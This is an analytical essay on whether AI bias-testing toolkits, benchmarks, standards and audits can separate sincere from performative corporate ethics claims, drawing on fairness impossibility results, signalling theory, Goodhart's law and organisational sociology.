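# Standardised Evaluations and Open-Source Bias Detection Tools as Checks on Ethical Claims about AI

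## Bias tests and the charge of ethics washing

Employers, lenders and courts use artificial intelligence (AI) systems to help decide whom to interview, lend to or release on bail. The organisations that build or use these systems often say they are fair, and many include that promise in their published ethical principles. A bias test checks part of the promise numerically by comparing a system's results for one group of people with its results for another. Over the past decade, researchers, companies and standards bodies have produced free software for such comparisons, along with shared test sets, written standards and methods for outside audits. Supporters hope to use these to distinguish promises that shape an organisation's conduct from those made for show.

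Publishing principles is nearly standard among the best-known AI developers but less common across the wider industry. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020), a report on how developers could support their claims about their systems, found that more than 80 AI organisations, including Google, had published principles. The World Benchmarking Alliance's *Tech sector progress on AI accountability threatens to stall* reviewed 200 influential technology firms, from chip makers to online platforms, and found that 77 (38%) had public AI principles. Only 24 explained how they govern AI internally. None showed that it had carried out a comprehensive human rights impact assessment, a study of whom a system might harm and how.

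Some companies publish AI principles because investors ask them to. The World Benchmarking Alliance, a non-profit organisation, brought together a group of investors who approached 44 technology companies from September 2022 onwards. Within a year and a half, according to the Alliance's *Plugging the AI transparency gap* (2025), 19 of the 44 had issued their first AI principles, and some companies acknowledged that the investors had prompted or hastened a disclosure. A statement issued on request may still be sincere, but writing principles is much easier than changing a product, so publishing them is weak evidence that anything else has changed.

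The wording of an ethical promise is also little guide to whether a company will keep it. Two companies can both promise to avoid unfair bias when only one of them would delay a launch over a bad result. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* observed that ethics principles are not binding, and that outsiders are often badly placed to judge whether a developer's actions match them and have no means of holding the developer to account when they don't.

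### Where the charge came from

Ethics washing means using ethical language, boards, principles or tests to look responsible without changing conduct. The term is modelled on "greenwashing", the older term for false environmental credentials. *Ethics as an escape from regulation* (Wagner, 2018) contains an early printed use of it, with a footnote crediting a talk by Chris Marsden in Cambridge on 29 May 2018.

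Wagner argued that policymakers who could not agree on rules for technology were turning to ethics as an easier option, making "ethics" the new "industry self-regulation". In one of Wagner's examples, a member of the ethics team at Google DeepMind, the AI laboratory, repeatedly told a conference panel how ethically the company was acting, while blaming the British government for a scandal over the health data of 1.6 million people, which had been shared without a legal basis. Wagner also asked why the European Commission planned to draft AI ethics guidelines based on the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights instead of simply calling for those rights to be implemented. Guidelines, Wagner argued, would turn the rights into aspirations that nobody could claim in court.

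To tell serious commitments from thin ones, Wagner proposed six minimum criteria:

- early and regular participation by all relevant stakeholders
- a mechanism for independent outside oversight
- transparency about why the organisation took its decisions
- a stable list of standards, with a plausible reason for choosing them over others
- no use of ethics as a substitute for human rights
- a clear statement of how the commitments relate to the law, including what happens when the two conflict

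These requirements are all procedural. An organisation could meet every one and still run a system that rejects qualified women more often than qualified men, and an outsider going through the checklist would not find out.

Floridi (2019), in *Translating Principles into Practices of Digital Ethics*, noted that more than 70 sets of recommendations on AI ethics had appeared within two years, and described two abuses that this abundance allowed. "Ethics shopping" is picking principles from the many on offer to justify what one already does. "Ethics bluewashing", his name for ethics washing, is making unsubstantiated or misleading claims, or taking superficial measures, to appear more ethical than one is. A company can easily do both by picking principles that fit its present practice, publicising them widely and changing nothing, often for a fraction of what it would cost to deal with the problem.

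Floridi proposed public evidence as the remedy. He argued that metrics for trustworthiness would let users compare products and spot bluewashing, and that certification could in the longer term make bluewashing as shameful as greenwashing. For a common standard, he pointed to the EU's 2019 guidelines for trustworthy AI, disclosing that he sat on the expert group behind them. His article, a short editorial letter, gives no data on how well certification has worked against greenwashing, so the analogy is a reason to try measurement but not evidence that it works.

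Critics can also take the accusation too far. In *From Ethics Washing to Ethics Bashing*, Bietti (2020) agreed that technology companies were using ethics as a cover, but objected to the growing habit of treating all moral philosophy as public relations. She saw ethics as a way of inquiring into competing policies, which can't be reduced to a board or a code. Her point also applies to bias testing, because someone has to make a moral judgement about what a fair result would be before anyone can measure it.

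*Competing Visions of Ethical AI* (2026), a case study of OpenAI, uses "ethics washing" for cases where ethics becomes a reputational asset instead of a binding constraint, while product plans and release dates govern the real decisions. In *Ethics Suppression in AI Development*, Frimpong (2026) compared Google, OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft and proposed the term "ethics suppression" for a different failure, in which reviewers exist and may mean what they say but lose influence as competition grows. They have less time, they can advise but not stop a launch, and responsibility is split across legal, policy and engineering teams. Frimpong worked from governance documents, public statements and reports, which can illustrate this pattern but cannot show how often reviewers lost an argument. The distinction is still useful, because a company that never meant its principles and one whose ethics staff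 have lost their authority can look identical from outside, with the same web page and the same committee. Outsiders can therefore judge what the principles are worth better by examining results than by guessing at motives.

### Claims that other people can check

*Toward Trustworthy AI Development* proposed that developers move from principles to "verifiable claims", meaning falsifiable statements that can be tested against evidence and argument. "Last year our screening tool selected women at 95% of the rate at which it selected men" qualifies, unlike "We are committed to fairness", because anyone with the records can recalculate the figure and may get a different answer. The report compared this with air travel, where passengers trust an aircraft maker because of the technologies, norms, laws and institutions around aviation safety rather than the company's publicity. It recommended third-party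 audits, rewards for people who find bias in a system, and sharing information about incidents. It also warned that verification would not be enough by itself, because some important claims cannot be checked and governments and standards bodies still have to align developers' incentives with the public interest.

Four kinds of instrument now serve this purpose, and they do different jobs.

A bias detection toolkit is software, usually open source, that calculates how a system's decisions differ between groups. The analyst supplies a table with one row per person and at least two columns, one for the person's group and one for the system's decision. The software can then compare how often each group gets the favourable decision. To compare mistakes, it also needs a column with the right answer, such as whether a borrower repaid. That column is often incomplete. A lender, for example, never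 learns whether the people it refused would have repaid. The output is a set of rates for each group and the differences or ratios between them.

AI Fairness 360 (from IBM), Fairlearn (which began at Microsoft) and Aequitas (from the University of Chicago) recur throughout the literature. *Bita* (Johnson, Magalhaes and de Souza Santos, 2025) classes Aequitas as a tool for detecting and reporting bias, and AI Fairness 360 as a broader framework that covers several stages of building a model. *A Multidimensional Approach to Ethical AI Auditing* (Teixeira, Cortés and colleagues, 2025) points out that both assess fairness but not the other commitments usually found in ethical principles, such as explainability, robustness and transparency. A good result from either therefore supports only a claim about fairness between the groups compared.

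Even that claim depends on which groups the analyst thought to compare. *humancompatible.detect* (Matilla, Němeček et al., 2025) illustrates the problem with invented data on three races (Green, Blue and Purple) and four age bands. The system accepts the same proportion of every race and of every age band, so checking race and age separately finds nothing wrong. Yet it rejects every young Blue applicant. The toolkit searches all the combinations and returns the one with the largest discrepancy, here "Race = Blue AND Age = 0-18". It also reports the size of the discrepancy, 0.111, which is the gap between the subgroup's share of the favourable outcomes and its share of the unfavourable ones.

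Finding the worst-treated subgroup is hard because attributes can be combined in so many ways. Matilla and colleagues calculate that the attributes protected under a California privacy law can yield up to 5,772,124,799 subgroups in US Census data. By their comparison, Fairlearn can handle combined groups that the user names but does not search for the worst-treated one, while AI Fairness 360 has one method that searches for it but is not guaranteed to find it. Matilla and colleagues make a competing tool, which gets a tick in every column of their comparison, but the gap in coverage is real. A developer who checks race and sex only separately can miss bias against a group defined by both, and so honestly but wrongly report that there is none.

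Some newer tools give advice instead of measurements. Johnson and colleagues built Bita, an assistant that takes a plain-language description of a system and replies with possible sources of bias, gaps in a test plan and ideas for further testing. Given test plans for a sign language translator, it flagged that they included no older signers. Such advice may improve a test, but it gives outsiders no figure to recompute. Developers can choose from many tools of both kinds. Johnson and colleagues compared Bita with 42 fairness testing tools, and the OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI* lists many more, along with general AI platforms and a program that finds anomalies in water use. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, states that it neither vets nor endorses the entries, so a listing is no sign of quality.

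A benchmark is a fixed set of test items with a scoring rule, so different systems can be compared on the same test. (The World Benchmarking Alliance uses the word for a rating of what companies disclose.) Benchmarks matter most for language models, which have no single decision to tabulate. A common one is BBQ, a set of multiple-choice questions in which some answers match social stereotypes. Because the items stay the same, anyone with access to the model can repeat the test, but the developer can also see the items in advance.

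A standard is a written specification, agreed by a standards body, of how to test or manage something. Examples include IEEE 7003-2024, on algorithmic bias, and ISO/IEC 23894:2023, on managing AI risks. An organisation that follows a standard's procedures produces documents and can then claim conformity. In principle, a standard could specify in advance which groups to compare and by what measure. Matilla and colleagues complain that regulations and standards increasingly require tests for bias "without any clear agreement on the precise definition".

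In a bias audit, someone other than the team that built a system compares its results across groups. The auditor may use a toolkit, a benchmark and a standard together. The audit adds independence, though how much depends on who chose the data and the measure. The auditor needs records or access to the system, and writes a report that the organisation may or may not have to publish.

### One hiring tool and several definitions of fairness

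All of these instruments need a definition of a fair result, and several are in common use. Suppose 100 people from group A and 100 from group B apply for a job, and 60 of the applicants from group A and 30 from group B are qualified. A screening tool selects 80% of the qualified people and 10% of the unqualified people in each group. It therefore selects 52 people from group A (48 qualified and 4 unqualified) and 31 from group B (24 qualified and 7 unqualified).

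| Measure | Group A | Group B | Equal? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection rate (selected ÷ all applicants) | 52 of 100 = 52% | 31 of 100 = 31% | No |
| True positive rate (qualified and selected ÷ all qualified) | 48 of 60 = 80% | 24 of 30 = 80% | Yes |
| False positive rate (unqualified and selected ÷ all unqualified) | 4 of 40 = 10% | 7 of 70 = 10% | Yes |
| Precision (qualified and selected ÷ all selected) | 48 of 52 = 92% | 24 of 31 = 77% | No |

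The selection rate is the share of a group that receives the favourable decision. Demographic parity, also called statistical parity, holds when the groups have the same selection rate. Here the rates are 52% and 31%, so the demographic parity gap is 21 percentage points. The impact ratio, a group's selection rate divided by that of the most selected group, is 31 ÷ 52, or 0.60.

US employment law has a rule of thumb for that ratio, called the four-fifths rule. Federal enforcement agencies generally treat a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as a sign of adverse impact (Code of Federal Regulations, 2024). With 52 selected from group A, the employer would need to select at least 42 from group B to meet the threshold, but the tool selects 31. This shortfall does not prove unlawful discrimination, because an employer can still defend the procedure by showing that it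 is job-related and consistent with business necessity. A low ratio therefore calls for further inquiry, and critics object when software treats 0.8 as the whole legal test.

The rule dates from 1978, well before hiring software of this kind existed. The EEOC, the US agency that enforces the law against job discrimination, discussed in *Title VII and AI* (2023) how existing law on adverse impact may apply to selection tools that use AI. It has since moved to withdraw the guidelines that contain the rule. In July 2026 the National Law Review reported that the agency projected final action for November 2026 and an effective date in January 2027, and that the change would not affect how other agencies apply the guidelines. The law firm Ogletree Deakins cautioned that the agency's agenda stated its intent and did not change existing law. Bias testers also use the rule's threshold independently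 of its legal status.

The remaining definitions take qualifications into account. Equal opportunity holds when qualified people have the same chance of selection in every group, as they do in the example, at 80%. Equal false positive rates hold when unqualified people have the same chance of selection in every group, which is also true in the example, at 10%. Many researchers combine these two conditions under the name of error rate balance or equalised odds. Predictive parity holds when the same share of the selected people is qualified in each group, that is, when precision is equal. The example fails this test because 1 in 13 of the people selected from group A are unqualified, against nearly 1 in 4 from group B.

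So the developer of this tool could correctly advertise equal error rates, and a critic could correctly report an impact ratio of 0.60 for the same 200 decisions.

### Why the definitions conflict

A more accurate tool would not remove the disagreement. A perfect one would select all 60 qualified people from group A and all 30 from group B, lowering the impact ratio to 0.50. A coin toss would select about 50 people from each group. It would satisfy demographic parity, the four-fifths rule, equal opportunity and equal false positive rates, but about 60% of those selected from group A and 30% from group B would be qualified.

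Adjusting the original tool to pass one test makes it fail another. To equalise selection rates by selecting 52 people from each group, the employer would have to take at least 22 unqualified people from group B, which has only 30 qualified applicants. Group B's false positive rate would rise to at least 31%, compared with 10% in group A. To equalise precision while still finding 80% of the qualified people in both groups, the employer would have to cut the unqualified selections from group B from 7 to 2. An unqualified person would then have a 10% chance of selection in group A and a 2.9% chance in group B.

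Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that this is a matter of arithmetic. Let p be a group's base rate, the share of its members who are qualified. Let PPV be the precision, FPR the false positive rate and FNR the false negative rate, which is the share of qualified people whom the tool misses. Then in every group

FPR = [p ÷ (1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV) ÷ PPV] × (1 − FNR)

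The equation comes from counting selections. In a group of N people, the tool wrongly selects FPR × (1 − p) × N and rightly selects (1 − FNR) × p × N. By the definition of precision, the ratio of wrong to right selections is (1 − PPV) ÷ PPV, and setting this equal to the ratio of the two counts and rearranging gives the equation. For group A the right-hand side is 1.5 × (4 ÷ 48) × 0.8 = 0.10, and for group B it is 0.43 × (7 ÷ 24) × 0.8 = 0.10. If two groups have the same precision and false negative rate but different base rates, their false positive rates must differ. The one useful exception is a tool that never selects an unqualified person, because both false positive rates are then zero. Such a tool would still fail demographic parity if it found the same share of qualified people in each group.

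Chouldechova was responding to a dispute about COMPAS, a score that US courts have used to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica examined scores from Broward County, Florida, and reported that black defendants who did not go on to reoffend were nearly twice as likely as their white counterparts to have been labelled high-risk. Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, replied that the score satisfied predictive parity. Chouldechova's analysis of 6,150 defendants supported both claims. At cut-offs of 4 and above on the ten-point scale, a high-risk label meant about the same probability of reoffending for either race, but the error rates were unequal across the range of cut-offs. The recorded reoffending rates were 51% for black defendants and 39% for white defendants, so a score with equal precision for both groups had to have somewhat unequal error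 rates.

The imbalance matters because courts may base penalties on the risk label. Chouldechova considered a simple policy in which high-risk defendants receive the maximum penalty and everyone else receives the minimum. Among people who would not reoffend, the expected difference in penalty between the races equals the gap between the two penalties multiplied by the gap in false positive rates. A score can therefore meet the vendor's definition of fairness and still lead to longer sentences, on average, for people in one group who would not reoffend.

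Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, reached a similar conclusion for systems that give each person a probability instead of a yes or no. They set three conditions. Scores should be calibrated within each group, so that, for example, 70% of the people with a score of 0.7 turn out to be positive cases. The average score for positive cases should be the same in both groups, and so should the average score for negative cases. All three conditions can hold together only if prediction is perfect or the two groups have the same base rate.

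A little algebra shows why. The assumption is that unqualified people have the same average score, x, in both groups, and qualified people have the same average score, y. Calibration makes the scores in a group add up to the number of qualified people in it, so if p is the share who are qualified, x(1 − p) + yp = p, which gives x = (1 − y) × p ÷ (1 − p). In group A this is x = 1.5 × (1 − y), and in group B it is x = 0.43 × (1 − y). Both can be true only if y is 1 and x is 0, which means the tool identifies with certainty who is qualified and who isn't.

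Kleinberg and colleagues also proved that a system can come close to meeting all three conditions only if its predictions are nearly perfect or the groups' base rates are nearly equal. The result holds for any method of producing the scores, including a panel of human judges. But it depends on taking the recorded outcomes as the truth. In the criminal justice example, the outcome is a future arrest, and if the police arrest members of one group more readily for the same behaviour, part of the difference in base rates comes from policing.

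Neither paper says which definition a developer should adopt. Chouldechova describes fairness as "a social and ethical concept, not a statistical one", which leaves the choice to the kind of moral argument that Bietti defends. The choice can reasonably depend on the setting. Chouldechova considers demographic parity well suited to employment and admissions, where law or policy may call for equal proportions, but hard to justify for predicting reoffending. However, a developer could also choose whichever measures make its product look fair, a statistical version of Floridi's ethics shopping. The vendor of the hiring tool could compute all four measures, find that two come out equal, and publish only those two as its fairness results. The figures would be correct, and anyone with the data could reproduce them. To judge them as evidence of commitment, an outsider would also have to know whether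 the vendor chose the measures before or after seeing the results.

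## When a test result can separate sincere from performative commitment

Two vendors of hiring software promise to avoid unfair bias. A week before launch, both find that their tools have an impact ratio of 0.60. One vendor postpones the launch, loses a customer and retrains the tool. The other tries different ways of grouping the applicants until the ratio rises above 0.8, and launches on time.

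Outsiders cannot observe motives, so it is more useful to define commitment by conduct. A sincere commitment shapes what an organisation does even when a test result is bad and acting on it requires a sacrifice. If the organisation drops the commitment or works around it once keeping it requires a sacrifice, the commitment is performative. Many promises are neither, because keeping them has not yet required any sacrifice. Commitment also comes in degrees. For example, a company may accept a month's delay for the sake of fairness but not the loss of its best-selling product.

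The definition must allow for a sincere firm whose system fails. Suppose a small lender finds that its credit model wrongly refuses women more often than men, pays for better data, and still cannot close the gap. The lender may lack skill or data, or the gap may be unavoidable, because groups with different base rates cannot have equal results on every measure. Its commitment is sincere if it still acts on the result, for example by limiting what the model decides. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* cites an account of trust that separates benevolence, integrity and ability, and links integrity to consistent follow-through. A bias score mostly reflects ability rather than the integrity that commitment requires.

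The opposite case is a cynical firm whose system passes the test and treats people well. Its managers may care only about publicity, but applicants have no complaint about its decisions, and an outsider has no grounds for calling its promise performative. The pass is good evidence about the tool but weak evidence about what the firm will do next year if a change in the pool of applicants opens a gap that is expensive to close. A regulator who only wants fair decisions today needs only the score, but a customer signing a five-year contract also needs evidence of how the firm will act later.

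A firm can fall short of its stated policy without being cynical. Crilly, Zollo and Hansen (2012), in *Faking it or muddling through?*, studied 17 multinational corporations through 359 interviews and found that firms under identical pressures departed from their policies in different ways and for different reasons. Where local units responded without coordination across the firm, the gap between policy and practice could be deliberate or unplanned. How a firm responds when someone points out the gap is better evidence of its sincerity than the gap itself.

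### The four premises

People who propose bias tests as a check on ethical promises rely on four premises:

1. Sincere commitment shows in conduct.
2. Tests measure the right thing.
3. Good results are harder to get without good conduct.
4. Outsiders can check.

The argument depends on all of these conditions. An outsider who can recompute every figure learns little if the test measures the wrong thing, and even a well-chosen test doesn't help if a firm can fake the result.

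Good conduct does not prove sincere commitment, because it can have other causes. If the fine for a biased tool exceeds the cost of repairing it, sincere and performative firms will both repair it. This helps applicants, but outsiders cannot tell which firms would have acted without the fine.

Ragnedda and Ruiu (2026), in *AI Audits Need a Power Test, Not Just a Fairness Score*, dispute the assumption that tests measure the right thing. Their example is an algorithm that US health systems used to choose patients for extra care. It predicted future health costs as a stand-in for medical need. Because the health system had spent less on Black patients than on white patients with comparable illnesses, Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same score. According to a 2019 study in *Science*, replacing cost with a closer measure of need would have raised the Black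 share of the selected patients from 17.7% to 46.5%. An auditor who checked only whether the system predicted costs equally well for both groups could have passed it.

Ragnedda and Ruiu use "bias laundering" for the wider danger that an institution makes a political choice about what to predict and an audit then gives that choice public authority, even if no auditor meant to hide anything. They want auditors to ask who defined the problem, who controls the system, who benefits, who is harmed by the errors, and who can contest a decision. But the researchers in the health case also used measurement to find the flaw, by comparing how ill patients with equal scores were. The case is therefore stronger evidence against a badly chosen test than against testing in general.

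Gaming is the main threat to the premise that good results are hard to get without good conduct. A firm games a test when it improves the score without improving what the score is meant to measure. In later experiments, researchers did this deliberately.

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) found in *Frontier AI Auditing* that most third-party assessments rely on public information and publicly accessible products. Such information rarely reveals the precise conditions of a test, or whether somebody softened or withheld a negative finding. Their paper is about the safety and security of the most capable AI systems, but a hiring vendor can withhold an unflattering bias test just as easily.

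### What makes a signal believable

Economists have studied a similar problem since *Job Market Signaling* (Spence, 1973) asked how employers can identify productive applicants before hiring them. In Spence's example, one group of workers produces 1 unit of value and another produces 2. Education does not change what they produce, but y units of it cost the less productive group y and the more productive group y/2, counting effort and time as well as money. The employer pays 2 to anyone with at least y* units of education and 1 to everyone else, so reaching y* raises any applicant's pay by 1.

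If y* is 1.5, a less productive worker would have to spend 1.5 to gain 1 and so doesn't study, while a more productive worker would spend only 0.75 and does. The employer's belief that educated workers are more productive is then correct. If y* were 0.8, everyone would study, and if it were 2.5, nobody would. Education separates the groups only when y* lies between 1 and 2.

In general, a signal separates two types when sending it pays one type and not the other. *Undermining Mental Proof* (2024) states the condition as a net gain for one type and a net loss for the other. For an ethical promise, that means

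cost to a sincere firm < benefit of being believed < cost to a performative firm

Suppose that passing a bias audit wins a vendor $1 million in contracts. A sincere vendor already tests and repairs its tools, so passing costs it another $200,000. A performative vendor would have to spend $1.5 million rebuilding its product, so it doesn't take the audit, and the result separates the two. But if a consultant can tune the product to the test for $100,000, both vendors pass.

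A larger reward can also destroy the signal. If a government makes the audit a condition of contracts worth $2 million, even the performative vendor will spend $1.5 million to pass. If that vendor cannot game the test, applicants benefit from the rebuilt product, but passing no longer distinguishes it from a sincere vendor. Improving firms' behaviour and identifying which firms are sincere are separate aims, and a policy can achieve one without the other.

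An expensive commitment is evidence of sincerity only if it costs insincere firms more than sincere ones. Sponsoring an ethics conference fails this test because it costs every sponsor about the same. *Same Firms, Different Verdicts* (2026), a study of environmental ratings, applies Spence's reasoning to corporate pledges. It contrasts spending that a firm cannot recover, such as refitting a factory to cut emissions, with nearly costless acts such as publishing a net-zero pledge or endorsing a voluntary framework. Publishing a page of AI principles is also nearly costless.

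In Spence's job market, employers see how productive their recruits are and correct mistaken beliefs, but the public seldom learns how a hiring tool treated applicants after launch. Spence also assumed that job seekers enter the market too rarely to build a reputation for honesty. AI companies make promises year after year, so they have a reputation to lose, but only if somebody records whether they kept those promises.

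AI is making some signals easier to fake. *Generative AI as Economic Agents* (2024) models a professor who writes reference letters for an employer to read. When AI cuts the cost of a strong letter from 4 to 1, the probability that the employer takes the letter into account falls from two-thirds to one-sixth, because weaker students can now get strong letters too. Written ethics policies and impact assessments could become less informative for the same reason. Vaccari (2026), in *The Market for AI-Assisted Signaling*, models applicants who can also offer evidence that AI cannot easily produce for them, such as a supervised work trial, and finds that such evidence can restore some of the lost information. For a hiring tool, the nearest equivalent is a test that an outside party runs on data the vendor has not seen.

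### How far a pass should change an outsider's mind

Real tests rarely separate the types completely. Bayes' theorem gives the amount by which an imperfect test should change a belief, and invented figures are enough to show the arithmetic. Take 200 firms, of which 100 are sincere and 100 performative. If 90% of the sincere firms and 30% of the performative ones pass a test, 120 firms pass and 90 of them are sincere. A pass therefore raises the probability that a firm is sincere from 50% to 75%:

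P(sincere | pass) = (0.5 × 0.9) ÷ (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3) = 0.75

Now suppose that gaming the test lifts the performative firms' pass rate to 85%. Then 175 firms pass, 90 of them sincere, so the probability that a passing firm is sincere is 51%. The sincere firms pass as often as before, but a pass is now almost no evidence of sincerity.

| Illustrative case | Sincere before test | Sincere firms that pass | Performative firms that pass | Sincere, given a pass | Sincere, given a fail |
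|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original test | 50% | 90% | 30% | 75% | 12.5% |
| Gamed test | 50% | 90% | 85% | 51% | 40% |
| Harder test | 50% | 60% | 10% | 86% | 31% |
| Original test, fewer sincere firms | 20% | 90% | 30% | 43% | 3% |

The strength of the evidence from a pass depends on the ratio of the sincere firms' pass rate to the performative firms' pass rate, which is 3 for the original test and 1.06 for the gamed one. The harder test raises the ratio to 6 but fails 40 of the 100 sincere firms. If only a fifth of firms are sincere, a firm that passes the original test is still more likely to be performative than sincere.

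A firm with a 30% chance of passing a test can improve its odds without any technical skill by repeating it. If it runs the test five times on fresh samples, and the results are independent, its chance of passing at least once is 1 − 0.7⁵, or about 83%. It can then publish one pass and leave out the other four results. Repeating the test on overlapping data would help less, but an outsider who sees only the published pass cannot tell how many attempts came before it.

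### Goodhart's law

The British economist Charles Goodhart gave his name to the problem of measures that stop working once people act on them. *Robustness to fundamental uncertainty in AGI alignment* (2018) quotes his original version, in which a pattern in the data is likely to break down "once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". In the more popular version, a measure that becomes a target stops being a good measure. The paper also describes French-colonial Hanoi, where officials paid a bounty for rat tails to reduce the number of rats. Rat catchers cut off the tails and released the rats to breed.

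*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways a measure can diverge from a goal, and all four can affect bias tests.

- Regressional: the measure equals the goal plus some random noise, so whoever picks the highest scores also picks good luck. A buyer who chooses the vendor with the smallest measured gap out of 50 should expect a larger gap in use, even if every vendor was honest.
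- Extremal: the link between measure and goal holds in the ordinary range and breaks down outside it. A smaller gap in selection rates may usually go with more careful design, but a gap of zero may come from a tool that ignores qualifications, like a coin toss.
- Causal: someone changes the measure without changing the goal, as when a teacher alters grades and nobody learns any more than before. An employer could do this by removing awkward cases from the table before computing the impact ratio.
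- Adversarial: people with different aims respond to the measure, as the rat catchers did. A vendor that cares only about sales may train its model on the published test items.

Only the adversarial variant of Goodhart's law requires a second party with aims of its own. The regressional variant can occur without bad faith, so an outsider who finds a good score alongside poor treatment cannot conclude that the firm cheated. Manheim and Garrabrant link the adversarial variant most closely to Campbell's law, which holds that the more people rely on a social indicator for decisions, the more pressure there is to corrupt it. A bias score that nobody uses may therefore be fairly reliable, and may become less so once regulators and customers start to act on it.

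How much damage this does depends on how the measure errs. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish a weak form of the law, in which pushing the measure too far is useless for the goal, from a strong form, in which it is harmful. They prove that which form applies depends on how often the measure and the goal differ by a very large amount, which is described by the tails of the discrepancy between them. When very large errors are common enough, the highest scores come mostly from cases in which the measure is badly wrong. An extraordinarily good score on a bias test is therefore a reason to be suspicious and to examine the individual decisions behind it.

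### Symbolic compliance

Signalling theory assumes that the audience wants the truth, which sociologists have given reasons to doubt. Meyer and Rowan (1977), in *Institutionalized Organizations*, argued that organisations adopt the offices, programmes and procedures that society regards as proper because these bring legitimacy and resources, whether or not they improve the work. The procedures often get in the way of daily tasks, so organisations loosen the connection between the two, which Meyer and Rowan called decoupling. For example, they wrote that "Hospitals treat, not cure, patients" and that hospitals try to ignore their cure rates. A company that lets ethics reviewers advise on a launch but not stop it fits the same pattern.

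Meyer and Rowan also noticed that outsiders such as accrediting agencies, boards of trustees and government departments cooperate by accepting credentials at face value, because inspection is disruptive and may uncover something embarrassing. This need not involve fraud. In their account, people in a decoupled organisation often believe in what they are doing and work hard behind the scenes to make it succeed, which fits the evidence from Crilly and colleagues.

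The law can encourage the same habit. Lauren Edelman argued in a 1992 article, summarised in Talking About Organizations' *Organizations and Law*, that US civil rights law prohibited job discrimination without clearly defining it, so employers decided for themselves what it meant and measured their own compliance. *Working Law* (Edelman, 2016) describes how employers adopted largely symbolic policies, and how judges came to treat having a policy or a diversity training programme as a sign of fair practice without asking whether it worked. This gives a buyer of hiring software a reason to prefer a certificate to a thorough investigation, since the certificate may protect the buyer in a lawsuit and an investigation may produce evidence against the buyer.

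In *The Audit Society* (1997), the accounting scholar Michael Power argued that auditors increasingly examine an organisation's own systems of control instead of the underlying work, and that organisations reshape their work to make it easier to audit. Someone auditing an AI system this way would confirm that the vendor has a fairness policy and a testing schedule without computing a selection rate.

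A company can also do everything it promised and still miss the goal. Bromley and Powell (2012), in *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk*, distinguish a gap between policy and practice from a gap between means and ends, and argue that the means–ends gap has become more common and more consequential. It arises where it is hard to see whether an activity produces the intended result, and it often diverts resources from the goal. A vendor might faithfully test every model each quarter while its customers hire as unequally as before. *How Companies Restrain Means–Ends Decoupling* (2024) argues that research on corporate responsibility should study what such activities achieve as well as whether companies carry them out. For bias testing, that means tracking what happens to the people the system assessed.

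### Acts that carry more information than a score

Better evidence comes from acts that would cost a performative firm more than a sincere one. Imbrie, Daniels and Toner of CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, described four ways to give a promise a price in *Decoding Intentions* (2023):

- tying hands, by making a public commitment that is embarrassing to break, such as a promise to test AI models
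- sunk costs, which the firm pays from the start, such as investment in testing facilities
- instalment costs, which the firm agrees to keep paying in future, such as continuing verification of its systems
- reducible costs, which the firm pays up front but can recover through its later actions, such as investment in models that are easier to interpret

Under Spence's condition, a signal separates sincere firms from performative ones only if it costs the sincere firms less. A testing laboratory costs both about the same, so a rich performative firm can buy one. A penalty owed only when a firm breaks its word separates them better, because a firm that means to keep its word expects to pay little. Paying in instalments also helps, because a firm that loses interest can withdraw only by stopping its payments, which outsiders may notice.

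A public promise constrains a firm only if somebody penalises the firm for breaking it. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) scored 16 companies on promises that AI developers began making to the US government in 2023. At least 14 of the 16 got credit for naming inappropriate uses of their systems, which takes a paragraph of text. Only five (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI) got credit for reporting safety evaluations, which takes work and may reveal something unwelcome. A low score could mean that a company broke its promise or that it did the work in private, but companies made the easier disclosure far more often. The study recommends clearly defined commitments and mechanisms for public verification.

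The simplest way for a firm to commit itself in a bias test is to fix the cut-off before testing. It can publish in advance the groups, the measure, the data, the cut-off and what it will do if the tool falls short. This prevents it from choosing the most favourable measure afterwards, or from running five tests and publishing one. A performative firm may still choose a lenient cut-off, or one it knows from a private trial that it can meet. Letting an outsider set the cut-off and supply the data removes most of that advantage.

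Publishing failed tests is evidence of a sincere commitment, because a performative one is meant to make the firm look good. A sincere firm also suffers from the bad publicity, but it can later report that it fixed the problem. Firms can manipulate this evidence by admitting a minor fault and hiding a serious one, so a complete list of the tests a firm has run is more informative than a selective admission.

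Withdrawing a profitable product because of a bad result comes closest to the definition of sincere commitment. Suppose, again for illustration, that 40% of sincere firms and 5% of performative ones would do this. Starting from even odds, a withdrawal would raise the probability of sincerity to 89%, more than a pass on any test in the table would. But looking only for withdrawals would miss most sincere firms, since 60% of them would try something else first. Some organisations have withdrawn a system after a test, but companies also abandon products that sell badly. A withdrawal is strong evidence only when the product was making money and the test result was the real reason.

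Giving outsiders access should be riskier for a firm that has more to hide. But honest firms also have reasons to refuse, because full access can expose trade secrets or applicants' personal data, and CSET lists the tension between transparency, privacy and security among the trade-offs of costly signals. Refusing access is therefore weaker evidence of insincerity than granting it is of sincerity. More checking can also reduce what the checker learns. In Vaccari's model, this can happen when employers demand more supervised evidence and the company selling AI assistance responds by switching from stronger applicants to weaker ones. The model concerns job applicants, but firms that sell help with passing audits could adapt in a similar way.

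Under the thorough access that Brundage and colleagues describe, auditors would interview staff, see non-public information, including governance records and the model's internals, and choose their own measures instead of confirming the company's. Standard terms of engagement would keep companies from seeking out a lenient auditor. The findings would also need an expiry date, since changes to a system can make an accurate conclusion misleading within days or weeks.

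Brundage and colleagues grade audits on four levels of assurance. At the lower levels, auditors rely more on what the company tells them. The best current audits reach only the lowest level. Auditors can rule out deception serious enough to change their conclusions only at the highest level, and Brundage and colleagues judge that the top two levels are not yet technically or organisationally feasible.

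## Mathematical limits on auditing a developer who may cheat

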